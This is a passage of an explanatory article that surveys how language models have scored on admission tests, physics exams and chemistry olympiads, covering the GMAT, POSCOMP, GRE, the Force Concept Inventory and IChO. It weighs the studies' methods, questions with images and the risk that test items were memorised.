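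The researchers gave the models only text, and rewrote questions with pictures as word problems. One question originally showed a triangle. The rewritten version describes a right-angled triangle with angles of 30 and 60 degrees and a hypotenuse of 12, and asks for its area, which is 18√3. A candidate would have had to read those facts from the diagram, so the rewritten questions no longer test that skill. Describing the diagrams still didn't make geometry easy, since more than half of the models' quantitative mistakes were in geometry and a few other topics, such as sets and exponents.

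Ashrafimoghari and colleagues also compared the models with students at 50 leading business schools. GPT-4 Turbo's total score was higher than the average for new students at all but seven of the schools, and GPT-4's was higher at all but nine. They conclude that GPT-4 Turbo would have had a high chance of admission. There is good reason to doubt this because, as they acknowledge, schools also consider work experience, leadership and other qualities that the GMAT doesn't test.

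### POSCOMP

POSCOMP has 70 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, on mathematics, computer science fundamentals and computing technology. Every candidate gets the same questions, so raw scores are easier to compare than on the GMAT. Viegas, Gheyi and Ribeiro (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of LLMs in Solving POSCOMP Questions*, tested four chatbots in March 2024 on the 2022 and 2023 exams. The examiners had cancelled one question on each exam, leaving 69 on each.

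| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 57 (83%) | 59 (86%) |
| Gemini 1.0 Advanced | 49 (71%) | 53 (77%) |
| Le Chat (Mistral Large) | 48 (70%) | 50 (72%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 44 (64%) | 45 (65%) |
| Average candidate | 29.2 (42%) | 32.6 (47%) |

All four models comfortably beat the average candidate. Viegas and colleagues also report that GPT-4 outscored all 617 people who took the 2023 exam, but they give two figures for the best human score. One is 84.05%, or 58 correct answers, one fewer than GPT-4. The other is 85.5%, or 59 correct answers, which would mean GPT-4 tied for first place.

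The papers contained only six valid questions with images, such as circuits and diagrams of how parts of a program relate to each other. GPT-4 got five right, Claude three and Gemini two. Le Chat also got three right, using only the text because it couldn't take images. It chose the right option in one case by reasoning that a diagram of furniture types was unlikely to make "chair" a kind of "table". An image question like this, whose options give the answer away, doesn't test whether a model can read the image.

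In a second test on the whole 2023 exam, the researchers gave GPT-4 and Gemini a screenshot of each question and asked in Portuguese for the answer. GPT-4 fell from 59 right answers to 40, and Gemini fell from 53 to 11, fewer than the roughly 14 expected from guessing. The screenshots were in Portuguese, while the first test had used English translations of the same questions, so the drop may not be entirely due to reading text from an image. It is still one of the largest effects of test setup in any of these studies.

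Some of the lost marks weren't the models' fault. One 2023 question describes a computer that takes 60 nanoseconds to read its main memory. It asks how fast a cache, a small extra memory, must be to cut the average to 20 nanoseconds if the cache has the required data 90% of the time. All four chatbots set up the calculation like this, where *T* is the time for the cache:

$$0.9T + 0.1 \times 60 = 20$$

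This gives about 15.6 nanoseconds, which wasn't an option, so they chose the closest one, 14. The answer is exactly 14 if the computer always checks the cache before the main memory. The official answer, 24, can't be right, because with a 24-nanosecond cache the average would be at least 27.6. Viegas and colleagues suggest that examiners could use such disagreements to find faulty questions.

In spring 2025, they added the 2024 exam and tested four newer models: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63 of that exam's 68 valid questions correctly (93%), and the other three got 59 or 60. The best of the 778 human candidates got 56 (82.3%), and the average was about 34. All four models therefore beat every candidate, whereas only GPT-4 had come close in the first round.

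For the 2023 exam, the study gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's score as 63 in one place and 66 in another, both well above the 53 that Gemini 1.0 Advanced got a year earlier. Instead of single questions in English, the newer models received the original Portuguese exam as PDF files, with up to 20 questions in each. That seems harder, if anything, so the new setup is unlikely to explain the improvement. Gemini had also become much better at reading exam papers, as its predecessor got only 11 answers right from Portuguese screenshots.

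Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less consistent. It got 16 of 18 mathematics questions right on the 2024 exam, but only half on the 2022 one. That was only slightly better than the average candidate's 43%, even though the model beat the best human on another year's exam.

### Newer models on graduate admission tests

In *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding*, Tang, Sundar and colleagues (2025) used a collection of 10,576 questions from five admission and English-language tests, including the GRE. They compared several models, including GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, with five students who had recently prepared for at least one of the tests. These are the GRE results when the prompt asked the models to reason step by step.

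| Question type | Students | GPT-4V | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text completion | 76.2% | 77.4% | 73.4% |
| Sentence equivalence | 81.5% | 81.0% | 86.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 70.2% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Quantitative comparison | 68.1% | 57.3% | 84.1% |
| Numeric entry | 73.7% | 38.0% | 33.9% |
| Data interpretation | 55.5% | 56.0% | 36.5% |

The last two rows are hard to believe. Numeric entry questions require a number and offer no options, but the mathematics is at school level. GPT-4 got 82.5% on the whole quantitative section in OpenAI's 2023 test, and GPT-5 is a much stronger model. All six models that Tang and colleagues tested got between 25% and 38% on numeric entry with this prompt, which suggests a shared problem. The marking software may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, or some figures may not have reached the models. Without a check of the individual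 answers, these rows are weak evidence about GPT-5's ability in mathematics.

A more careful study comes from Iran, where a national exam selects candidates for doctoral programmes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) used 433 four-option questions in electrical and computer engineering from the 2024 and 2025 exams. The models answered every question in both Persian and English.

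| Model | Text only | With a figure | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 73% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 72% | 78% |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 56% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 54% | 71% |

The four models score nearly the same on questions without figures. Almost all of the difference in their totals comes from the 171 questions with a circuit, graph or other figure. Figures also explain why Claude appeared weaker in electrical engineering (64%) than in computer engineering (77%). About 61% of the electrical engineering questions have a figure, compared with 23% of the computer engineering questions, and Claude did about equally well in both subjects on questions without figures.

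No model's total differed significantly between the two languages. Each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in only one of the two languages, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with language. The researchers ran each version only once, so they couldn't tell how many answers would have changed if they had asked the same questions twice in Persian.

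The researchers also faced a version of the Bing Chat problem, because they reached all the models through Perplexity, a search service that lets users choose a model, rather than through the four companies' own products. Perplexity doesn't show its instructions or the temperature, and the researchers left its web search on, so the models may have looked things up. Using one service for all four models makes the comparison more even than one between Bing Chat and ChatGPT, but Perplexity may not suit every model equally well. If it handled images better for GPT-5 than for Claude, for example, that would affect the scores on figure questions. Unlike the 2023 GRE study, this one reports when the tests took place (October 2025), which settings the researchers chose and which they couldn't control.

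## Physics exams

ChatGPT would have narrowly passed first-year physics at an American university in January 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave it homework, in-class questions, programming exercises and a final exam from Kortemeyer's past courses at Michigan State University, and graded the answers as if a student had written them.

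### A first-year university course

| Part of the course | Weight | ChatGPT's score | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 55% | 11.00 |
| Clicker questions | 5% | 93% | 4.65 |
| Programming | 5% | 120% | 6.00 |
| Exams | 70% | 47% | 32.90 |
| Total | 100% | | 54.55 |

The total earns a grade of 1.5 out of 4.0. That is enough for course credit, but students need an average of 2.0 to graduate. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead give the total as 53.05% in *GPTEval*, a survey of early tests. The weights produce exactly that figure if the programming score is 90%, so Kortemeyer may have lowered the programming score in the later journal version.

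ChatGPT's two highest scores, for clicker questions and programming, are less impressive than they look. Clicker questions are multiple-choice questions that students answer during a lecture. ChatGPT got 10 of 12 right, or 83%, but the course gave 60% credit for wrong answers to encourage participation, which raised the score to 93%. The programming task was to simulate a negative charge flying between two positive ones. ChatGPT's first program had the force pointing the wrong way and moved the charge twice in each step. ChatGPT corrected both mistakes after Kortemeyer pointed them out, and it earned a 20% bonus for an optional graph. Students could get similar help, and according to Kortemeyer none of them had done as well.

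ChatGPT solved only 55% of the 76 homework problems, even though it had up to five attempts at most of them, with hints between attempts. Its main difficulty was arithmetic, and it made calculation errors in 25 of the 51 numerical problems. In one gas problem, it gave 82, 113, 191 and 195 cubic metres in turn for an expression that equals about 126. It solved 68% of the thermodynamics problems but only 36% of those on special relativity. Kortemeyer attributes the lower score to the square roots in the relativity formulas.

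On the exam, only the first answer counted and Kortemeyer gave no hints. ChatGPT got 14 of 30 questions right. Kortemeyer estimates that marking its working by hand would have given about the same score, between 46% and 50%, because five of its answers were wrong only due to arithmetic and five of its right answers came from flawed reasoning.

The score on this one mechanics exam was used for every exam in the course, so 70% of the total depends on 30 questions. Three more correct answers would have raised the total to about 61%, enough for a grade of 2.0. Chance also affected ChatGPT's results. One thermodynamics problem appeared in both the homework and the exam with different numbers, and ChatGPT solved it in the exam but not in the homework, where it had more attempts.

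### The Force Concept Inventory

Students can often solve standard physics problems by finding the right formula, without understanding why it applies. The Force Concept Inventory, which physics education researchers published in 1992, tests understanding more directly. It has 30 multiple-choice questions about forces and motion, each with five options, and needs almost no calculation. The wrong options match beliefs that students commonly hold. For example, before their course, about three-quarters of one class thought that a truck hitting a small car exerts more force on the car than the car exerts on the truck, when the two forces are in fact equal. The test's developers treat 60% as the score at which a student has barely begun to use Newton's ideas coherently.

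ChatGPT scored 60% in Kortemeyer's study. Two papers by the physicist Colin West then compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. *AI and the FCI* (2023) used only 23 of the 30 questions on the Force Concept Inventory, because describing the figures in the other seven would have changed the task too much. *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) used all 30 and described those figures.

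| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 15 (65%) | 22 (96%) |
| All 30 | 15 (50%) | 28 (93%) |

GPT-3.5 apparently missed all seven added questions. Including them lowered its score from above to below the median of West's students, which was 56% at the end of a 2018 course. On all 30 questions, GPT-3.5 ranked at the 39th percentile of those students and GPT-4 above the 96th.

OpenAI's results for AP Physics 2 suggest a smaller gain, from a 3 for GPT-3.5 (30th to 66th percentile) to a 4 for GPT-4 (66th to 84th).

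### What the wrong answers looked like

In one question on the Force Concept Inventory, a steel ball is being swung in a circle on a string when the string breaks. West replaced the figure with compass directions and asked where the ball goes if it was moving north at that moment. The correct answer is north. GPT-3.5 correctly explained that the ball leaves along a tangent to the circle, but then said that the tangent pointed east and that gravity would pull the ball round to the west. GPT-4 answered correctly in two sentences.

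West found that nearly all of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations were random or self-contradictory, whereas students tend to reason consistently from a false belief. But Kortemeyer saw familiar student beliefs in ChatGPT's choices, such as the idea that a pushed object immediately moves in the direction of the push, regardless of its earlier motion. West's reading is more convincing because it is based on GPT-3.5's explanations. The test's wrong options were written to match students' beliefs, so even a random wrong choice will often look like a student's mistake.

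GPT-4 missed two questions. In one, it calculated correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. In the other, about pushing a box across a floor, it chose the option that would be right if air resistance mattered, and switched to the official answer when West told it to ignore it. When West asked for ten new responses to each question, about a third of GPT-3.5's answers varied substantially, while GPT-4's hardly changed.

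GPT-4's score of 28 out of 30 would be weaker evidence that it understood mechanics if the test had been in its training data. The test had been in use for three decades, and its questions and answers can be found online. West thought it was probably not in the training data, because most sites with solutions require a password or payment, many copies are scanned images, and the answers are usually stored apart from the questions. West also checked that Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages and a major source of training text, had not indexed the most likely sites. Kortemeyer changed the scenario and the order of the options in one question, and ChatGPT still got it right.

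These checks make it less likely that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, but they can't rule it out. As with the bar exam, GPT-4 could also have learned from similar material without seeing the test itself.

GPT-4 got one of West's more informal questions wrong, although it had answered a similar question correctly on the test. A parent describes racing toy vehicles off a table and asks whether the big truck lands further away because it is bulkier. GPT-4 answered that the truck's greater mass gave it more momentum, which carried it further. The likely reason is that the truck was moving faster when it left the table, since mass doesn't affect the fall if air resistance is negligible. The error is a reason for caution, but West tried only three such questions, too few to estimate how often this happens.

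### Mistakes in concepts, numbers and diagrams

A ball is thrown upward at 20 metres per second. How fast is it moving at half its maximum height? Dos Santos put this question to several chatbots in 2023, with 0, 10, 20 and 30 metres per second as the options. If *v*₀ is the starting speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the height, the speed *v* follows from

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2gh$$

At the top, *v* is zero, so 2*gh* equals *v*₀². At half that height, 2*gh* is half of *v*₀², which leaves

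$$v = \frac{v_0}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 14.1 \text{ metres per second}$$

None of the options is right. GPT-4 got 14.1 and suggested that the question might contain a mistake. The other chatbots all answered 10.

Bing Chat's algebra was correct, but it answered a different question because of a conceptual mistake. It assumed that the ball reaches half its maximum height in half the time it takes to reach the top. The ball moves faster at the start, so it has covered three-quarters of the distance after half the time.

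Bard used the right formula and took half the maximum height to be 10 metres, close to the true value of 10.2. With that value, the formula gives the square root of 204, or about 14.3, but Bard gave 10. The error was in this last calculation, though Dos Santos attributes it to the value of 10 metres. The answer options may have contributed, since 10 was the nearest one below the true answer.

GPT-3.5, which had answered the question in March, looked for the height at which the speed is halved instead of the speed at half the height.

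A diagram could have caused another kind of mistake. Suppose the question included a graph of the ball's speed against time, a straight line falling from 20 to zero in about two seconds. A model that misread it as a graph of height would calculate that the ball descended 20 metres at a steady 10 metres per second. It would give the same answer as Bing Chat and Bard, although its physics and arithmetic would be correct for a height graph. A marker who checks only the letter can't tell these mistakes apart, even though they need different remedies: better teaching material for the concept, a calculator for the numbers and better image reading for the graph.

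Dos Santos's study consisted of three conversations in which the researcher played a student, so it doesn't provide scores. GPT-4 and Bing Chat correctly gave the acceleration of a teddy bear at the top of its flight as 9.8 metres per second squared downwards, while Bard gave zero, a common student mistake. Bing Chat based its answer on web pages, but it also cited web pages for its wrong answer about the ball, so searching the web didn't guarantee a correct answer.

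GPT-4 was the best of the four overall, but it also got a concept wrong. In a conversation about a roller coaster loop, it told the student that the track has to push on a slow cart at the top, while a fast one may need only gravity. The opposite is true, because a faster cart needs a larger force towards the centre to stay on the circle, and since gravity is constant, the track has to supply the rest. A student who trusted GPT-4 because of its good answer about the ball could easily have believed this one.

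### Choosing the best of ten answers

Borovský, Hanč and Hančová (2023), in *Innovative approaches to high school physics competitions*, tested several chatbots on a problem from the regional round of the Slovak Physics Olympiad. The first part is to calculate the mass of nitrogen in a cylinder from its volume, pressure and temperature. For GPT-3.5 and Bard, the researchers generated ten solutions with the same prompt and showed the best one.

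Choosing the best of several attempts can raise a score enormously. If a chatbot has a 20% chance of solving a problem and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

On an exam with 30 problems like this, a chatbot would solve about six with one attempt at each. With ten attempts at each, it would produce correct solutions to about 27, but picking them out would require the answer key, which a candidate in an exam doesn't have. A user who makes one attempt can therefore expect the average score rather than the best-of-ten score, which shows what a chatbot can sometimes do.

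Extra attempts help less when a chatbot keeps making the same mistake. Five independent attempts would raise a 20% chance of answering correctly to 67%. In Kortemeyer's homework test, however, ChatGPT rarely recovered from a wrong first answer, because its later attempts in the same conversation repeated the mistake or added a new one.

In the Slovak pilot, even the best of ten was wrong.

| Chatbot | Calculated mass of nitrogen |
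|---|---|
| Correct answer | 11.3 g |
| GPT-3.5, best of ten | 1,143.7 g |
| Bard, best of ten | 9.97 g |
| Vicuna, an open model | 6.07 g |
| Claude 2, first answer | 0.70 g |

GPT-3.5 and Bard both used the right gas law and explained their steps, but they made arithmetic errors. Borovský and colleagues also criticise Bard for not converting to standard units. This did not affect the result, because kilopascals multiplied by litres give the same number as pascals multiplied by cubic metres.

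If all ten attempts failed, the chance of success per attempt was probably low, because a chance of 26% or more would produce ten failures in a row less than 5% of the time. This assumes that the researchers would have shown a correct solution if they had one. It also applies to only one problem, which they describe as within reach of an average high-school student.

Claude 2 corrected its answer after the researchers challenged it. GPT-4 got the right answer with a plugin that passed calculations to Wolfram Alpha, an online calculator. Both models had also received a longer prompt that told them how to set out a solution, so the pilot can't show how much of GPT-4's advantage came from the model itself. It does suggest that numerical mistakes were the easiest to fix.

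### Concept tests in other languages and with images

Once models could take images, researchers no longer had to describe the figures in words. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 physics concept tests, some of them in several languages, with 35 languages in all. They asked each question three times and checked the answer letters GPT-4o chose against the official answers. GPT-4o averaged 71% in English, ranging from 27% on a test about light rays to over 95% on a few others.

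On the Force Concept Inventory, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 20% in Punjabi, no better than guessing, to 74% in Portuguese. The low Punjabi score may reflect difficulty reading the script rather than weaker physics, because the questions were given as screenshots. Even GPT-4o's best result was well below the 93% that the older GPT-4 scored with West's descriptions, which probably made the questions easier.

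The results for all languages combined point the same way:

| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text only | 81% |
| With an image that isn't needed | 79% |
| With an image that is needed | 49% |

An image in itself hardly mattered, but having to get information from one did. (Researchers have found similar trouble with images in chemistry.)

Kortemeyer and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's scores with the average scores of undergraduates who had finished a relevant course. GPT-4o did better in 69% of the comparisons, counting each language version separately. It did worse than students in laboratory skills, where it averaged 35% in English. The student averages come from whatever published studies the researchers could find, so the comparison is only approximate.

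By mid-2025, scores varied widely between models. Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, tested more than a dozen models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 102 questions, nearly all of which required reading an image. They ran each question ten times. The best model scored about 76% and the worst 21%, and the more expensive models weren't always better. The four tests they chose included the two on which GPT-4o had done particularly badly, one on light rays and one on diagrams in quantum mechanics, so the scores aren't a good measure of the models' general ability in physics.

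### A test the models had not seen

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of published questions by using a new 21-question test that had never appeared online. The test covers relative motion, such as how a falling object looks from a moving train. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they gave three models a screenshot of each question 30 times. They compared the models with 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento who had taken the same test.

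| | Average score | Questions right every time | Questions right less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| Students | 62% | | |

The models beat the average student on questions they can't have memorised, which is much better evidence of ability in physics than a high score on the Force Concept Inventory. Gemini 3 Flash also beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro, but by less than two questions.

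GPT-5.2 scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro largely because Tufino and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode. They wanted to run all three models at a temperature of 0.7, and OpenAI doesn't let users set the temperature while reasoning is on. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored 85% to 86%, which closes most of the gap.

The researchers also read all 1,890 responses and noted whether each one described the picture correctly, used the right physics and chose the letter that its reasoning supported. Most failures began with a misread picture. On one question about adding velocities, GPT-5.2 misread the drawing and was wrong all 30 times, so choosing the best of ten attempts would not have helped. About 84% of students got that question right.

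A single word could also cause a failure. The English version of one question translated an Italian phrase meaning "attached to the body" as "comoving", a word physicists associate with Einstein's relativity. GPT-5.2 got the question right 3% of the time with "comoving" and 80% of the time when the researchers changed the word to "attached". Both Gemini models answered correctly with either word.

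### University problems and olympiads

The best models now score near the maximum on ordinary university physics problems. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from late 2025, on problems in classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. Their scores were too high for the problem set to show whether they were better than earlier models. Electromagnetism was still the hardest subject, and the models still had some trouble with spatial problems.

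*Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost* (Larson, 2025) describes a test at the University of Illinois in which the free version of ChatGPT took a semester course in control systems, an engineering subject close to physics. It got an A on structured mathematical questions but 62% on open-ended ones, and finished with 82%, compared with a class average of 84.85%. Its final score was far higher than the 54.55% of 2023, but the courses and marking were different, and the free version of ChatGPT wasn't the strongest system available in early 2025.

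Olympiad problems make it easier to tell strong models apart, and researchers were still building new benchmarks at that level in August 2026, including *PhysElite* (2026). But a high score on such a benchmark isn't equivalent to a medal. The International Physics Olympiad awards 30 points for theory and 20 for a laboratory exam, and official markers give partial credit for working. A model that only reads and writes can take the theory paper, but its score should be compared with the contestants' theory scores, not with the medal boundaries for the whole competition.

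## Chemistry exams

ChatGPT did much worse than the average student on two general chemistry exams in 2023. Clark (2023), of Ohio State University, reported in *Investigating the Use of an Artificial Intelligence Chatbot with General Chemistry Exam Questions* that it answered 44% of the closed questions correctly, compared with a student average of 69%. If each question had four options, correcting for guessing as in the first section lowers these scores to about 25% for ChatGPT and nearly 60% for the average student.

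Mao and colleagues reported that ChatGPT scored lower than the weakest student on the questions that asked for a written answer. Clark found that it did better on questions that needed only general knowledge than on those that needed a specific skill, especially one taught mainly in lectures. The comparison with students is a little unfair, because ChatGPT had no access to the lectures and could use a lecturer's preferred method only if it appeared in the training data.

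The exam topics included naming compounds, gas calculations, electron configurations and the forces between molecules, according to Vanden Assem and Schrier, who re-examined 19 of the questions in a published comment on Clark's paper. ChatGPT's wrong answers were often logical enough to persuade a beginner. Clark therefore considered it unreliable as a source of explanations, but suggested that teachers could ask students to find and correct its mistakes.

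Leon and Vidhani (2023) reported a similar result from another early test in *ChatGPT Needs a Chemistry Tutor Too*. ChatGPT scored no higher than 37% on either multiple-choice or free-response questions.

In a 2026 study, Morbidoni and colleagues gave 345 school and university questions to OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The study is listed in Coe College's *Large Language Model (LLM) and Generative Pre-trained Transformer (GPT) References*, a reading list for chemistry teachers. Accuracy rose with each generation. The models generally understood the concepts but often made calculation mistakes, particularly on chemical equilibrium and balancing redox reactions. GPT-5 made far fewer of these mistakes than the older models.

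### Four chatbots as chemistry tutors

In September 2023, *Enhancing Chemistry Learning with ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Bard, and Claude* (dos Santos, 2023) compared four chatbots. Dos Santos played a student, as in the physics study, and had one conversation with each chatbot, asking it to lead the student to the answer with questions instead of giving it. ChatGPT and Bing Chat ran GPT-4, Bard ran PaLM 2, and Claude ran a version of Claude 2.

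The student began by admitting trouble with balancing reactions. ChatGPT wrote down H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O and asked the student to find the error, which is that the left side has two hydrogen atoms and the right side has four. Bing Chat had just promised not to give ready-made answers, but it replied with a five-step procedure and began to work through an example. The chemistry in both replies was sound, but they taught it differently. Since both chatbots ran GPT-4, the difference probably came from Bing Chat's search, instructions or Balanced mode, or from chance.

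Dos Santos judged the conversations in seven categories: teaching method, interaction, analogies, feedback, depth, personal touch and wider context. Dos Santos concluded that ChatGPT was clearly better than Bing Chat and slightly better than Bard and Claude.

The evidence is too weak to rank the chatbots. A chatbot that opened with a question in one conversation might have opened with a procedure in the next. The same person played the student, chose the categories after reading the answers, and judged the answers knowing which chatbot had written each one. The categories also overlap, since a chatty style could help with interaction, feedback and personal touch. None of them measures chemical errors, which an exam would penalise most. The conversations are still useful as examples of how the chatbots could behave with a student.

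### Why chemistry is hard for a language model

A single exam question can require students to do a multi-step calculation, read a spectrum and draw a molecule. It might ask them to identify a liquid that contains only carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, given that burning 0.440 g of it produces 0.880 g of carbon dioxide and 0.360 g of water.

Chemists count atoms in moles, a fixed and very large number of particles. The first part of the solution is stoichiometry, which means working out the amounts of substances in a reaction:

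- A mole of carbon dioxide weighs 44 g, so 0.880 g is 0.020 moles. Each molecule has one carbon atom, so the liquid contained 0.020 moles of carbon, weighing 0.240 g.
- A mole of water weighs 18 g, so 0.360 g is also 0.020 moles. Each molecule has two hydrogen atoms, which makes 0.040 moles of hydrogen, weighing 0.040 g.
- The remaining 0.160 g is oxygen. At 16 g per mole, that is 0.010 moles.

Carbon, hydrogen and oxygen are therefore in the ratio 2:4:1. If the question also gives the liquid's molar mass as 88 g/mol, the formula must be C₄H₈O₂. An error in one step carries into later ones. For example, a model that counts only one hydrogen atom per water molecule also gets the wrong amount of oxygen, because it calculates the oxygen by subtraction.

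Several substances have the formula C4H8O2, including ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate. To tell them apart, a chemist can use a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms appear as peaks whose position depends on the neighbouring atoms. The two substances produce the same pattern of peaks, but in different places. Each has a single peak from three hydrogen atoms, which is near 2.0 on the scale for ethyl acetate and near 3.7 for methyl propanoate. If the spectrum is an image, the model has to read that position from the axis.

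The last step is to draw the molecule. A model that can only write text often uses SMILES instead, which represents a molecule as a line of characters. C stands for carbon, O for oxygen and = for a double bond. Parentheses enclose a branch, and hydrogen atoms are usually left out. If the right answer is ethyl acetate, CC(=O)OCC, moving the last C to the beginning makes it wrong, because CCC(=O)OC is methyl propanoate.

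Models have become good at the middle step when they don't have to read an image. The reading list from Coe College also describes *NMR-Challenge for LLMs* (2025), which gave seven models 115 NMR problems from a student practice website, in plain text. The best students beat GPT-4o by 24 to 33 percentage points, depending on difficulty, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat the students by 13 to 19 points.

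### OpenAI's chemistry results

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored a 4 on the AP Chemistry exam (71st to 88th percentile) and GPT-3.5 scored a 2 (22nd to 46th percentile). GPT-4's score was the same with and without images.

OpenAI also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the 2022 local round of the US National Chemistry Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The exam has 60 questions with four options each. GPT-3.5 got 24 right and GPT-4 got 36. Random guessing would average 15 and would reach 24 or more less than 1% of the time, so it is unlikely to explain even GPT-3.5's score. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 20% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4.

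GPT-4 got 38 of the 60 questions right without images and 36 with them. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 204 questions with images from the local rounds of 2000 to 2025, or about eight per exam, for *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*. GPT-4 therefore probably received the same text in both runs for most of the questions, so the two-question difference doesn't show that the images lowered its score.

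GPT-4's answers could vary between runs because OpenAI ran the test at a temperature of 0.3. Suppose GPT-4 always gave the same answer to 50 of the questions and had an even chance of getting each of the other ten right. The scores from two runs would then differ by two or more questions about half the time. The 12-question gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is much harder to explain by chance.

### Olympiad questions with and without images

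Cui and colleagues tested the effect of images much more thoroughly. They gave 40 models 473 olympiad questions with images, consisting of the 204 local ones and 269 from the national exams of 1999 to 2025. GPT-5 scored 93.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.0% and o1 85.2%, but GPT-4o scored only 48.6%. Two models built for chemistry, ChemVLM-8B and ChemVLM-26B, got about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

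Cui and colleagues told every model to answer with only a letter, which probably explains much of the gap between GPT-4o and the leaders. GPT-5 and o1 still reason before they answer, while GPT-4o had to choose a letter immediately. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini, which also lacks built-in reasoning, to solve the questions step by step, its score rose from 48% to 75% on the local questions and from 52% to 71% on the national ones.

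They also removed the images and asked some of the models the same questions again.

| Model | Local, with image | Local, without | National, with image | National, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% | 52% | 88% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 45% | 78% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 39% | 52% | 36% |

Better models lost more without the images because they had been getting more from them. But o4-mini answered about half of the questions correctly without the images, twice the rate for guessing. The text and the options must often have been enough to rule out some answers, unless the model had learned the questions in training. Scores on questions with images therefore don't measure only the ability to read images.

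Cui and colleagues suggest that images can hurt weak models' performance, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, scored 2.4 percentage points higher on the local questions without the images. That difference is only five questions out of 204 and could easily be chance.

Accuracy also varied with the type of image. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got at least 97% of the questions with tables right, but did slightly worse on drawings of molecules and laboratory equipment. GPT-4o, by contrast, got 57% to 59% on molecules and only 32% to 47% on charts, so drawings of molecules were not its main weakness, at least on multiple-choice questions.

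On the 16 image questions from the 2025 national exam, GPT-5 averaged 86.3%, GPT-4.1 averaged 42.5%, and Cui and colleagues estimate that the human participants averaged 44.6%. They based the human figure on published cut-off scores, so it is only a rough guide to how people did on those questions. GPT-5 would still be ahead even if the estimate were considerably wrong. GPT-4.1 scored about a third of a question below the estimate, which is no evidence that it was worse than the participants.

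### The International Chemistry Olympiad

The International Chemistry Olympiad is harder, and its theory exam requires calculations, explanations and drawings rather than multiple-choice answers. In *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the 2025 and 2026 theory exams. In 2025, the gold medal standard in theory was 36.6 points out of 60, and the best contestant scored 57.1.

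| Model | 2025 exam | 2026 exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.95 | 54.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 47.98 | 54.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.49 | 45.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.77 | 54.84 (average of repeated runs) |

Three of the four models scored well above the gold standard in 2025, but far below the best contestant. On that year's physics olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than the best contestant.

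These four models scored higher in 2026, when they saw the original pictures, than in 2025, when they did not. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score also rose, from 35.82 to 48.98, although it received text descriptions in both years. The four models' increase therefore doesn't measure the value of images, as the 2026 exam may have been easier or the marking more generous.

Gemini 3.5 Flash marked all the 2026 answers, including its own. To check for bias, Zhao and colleagues had six models mark one set of Gemini's answers. The models' average marks ranged from 54.4 to 57.1, and GPT-5.5 gave the highest, so there is no sign that Gemini's marks favoured its own answers. Marking was less reliable for drawings of molecules. On 50 such answers, the four models that could process images gave at least half a point more than former olympiad medallists did in 5, 8, 9 and 21 cases respectively.

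The medallists' comments show that the models lost many points in chemistry by getting the structures of molecules wrong. In one question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the molecular formula might contain a misprint, then based its answer on the wrong carbon skeleton and scored zero. In other cases, a model named the right type of reaction but put a group of atoms in the wrong place. Across the chemistry exams, the models earned 78% of the points in physical chemistry, which is mainly calculation, but only 35% in stereochemistry, which is about how atoms are arranged in space.

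Zhao and colleagues also tested 12 models that can read images on three versions of four image questions from the 2025 exam. The models earned 53.7% of the points with the image, 48.7% with a careful description and 17.7% with neither. The questions had no answer options, so the models had much less information to work with when both the image and the description were missing. The image's advantage over the description is less certain because it is based on only four questions. On the physics questions in the same test, the models scored slightly higher with the description than with the image.

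### One model, two scores on the same exam

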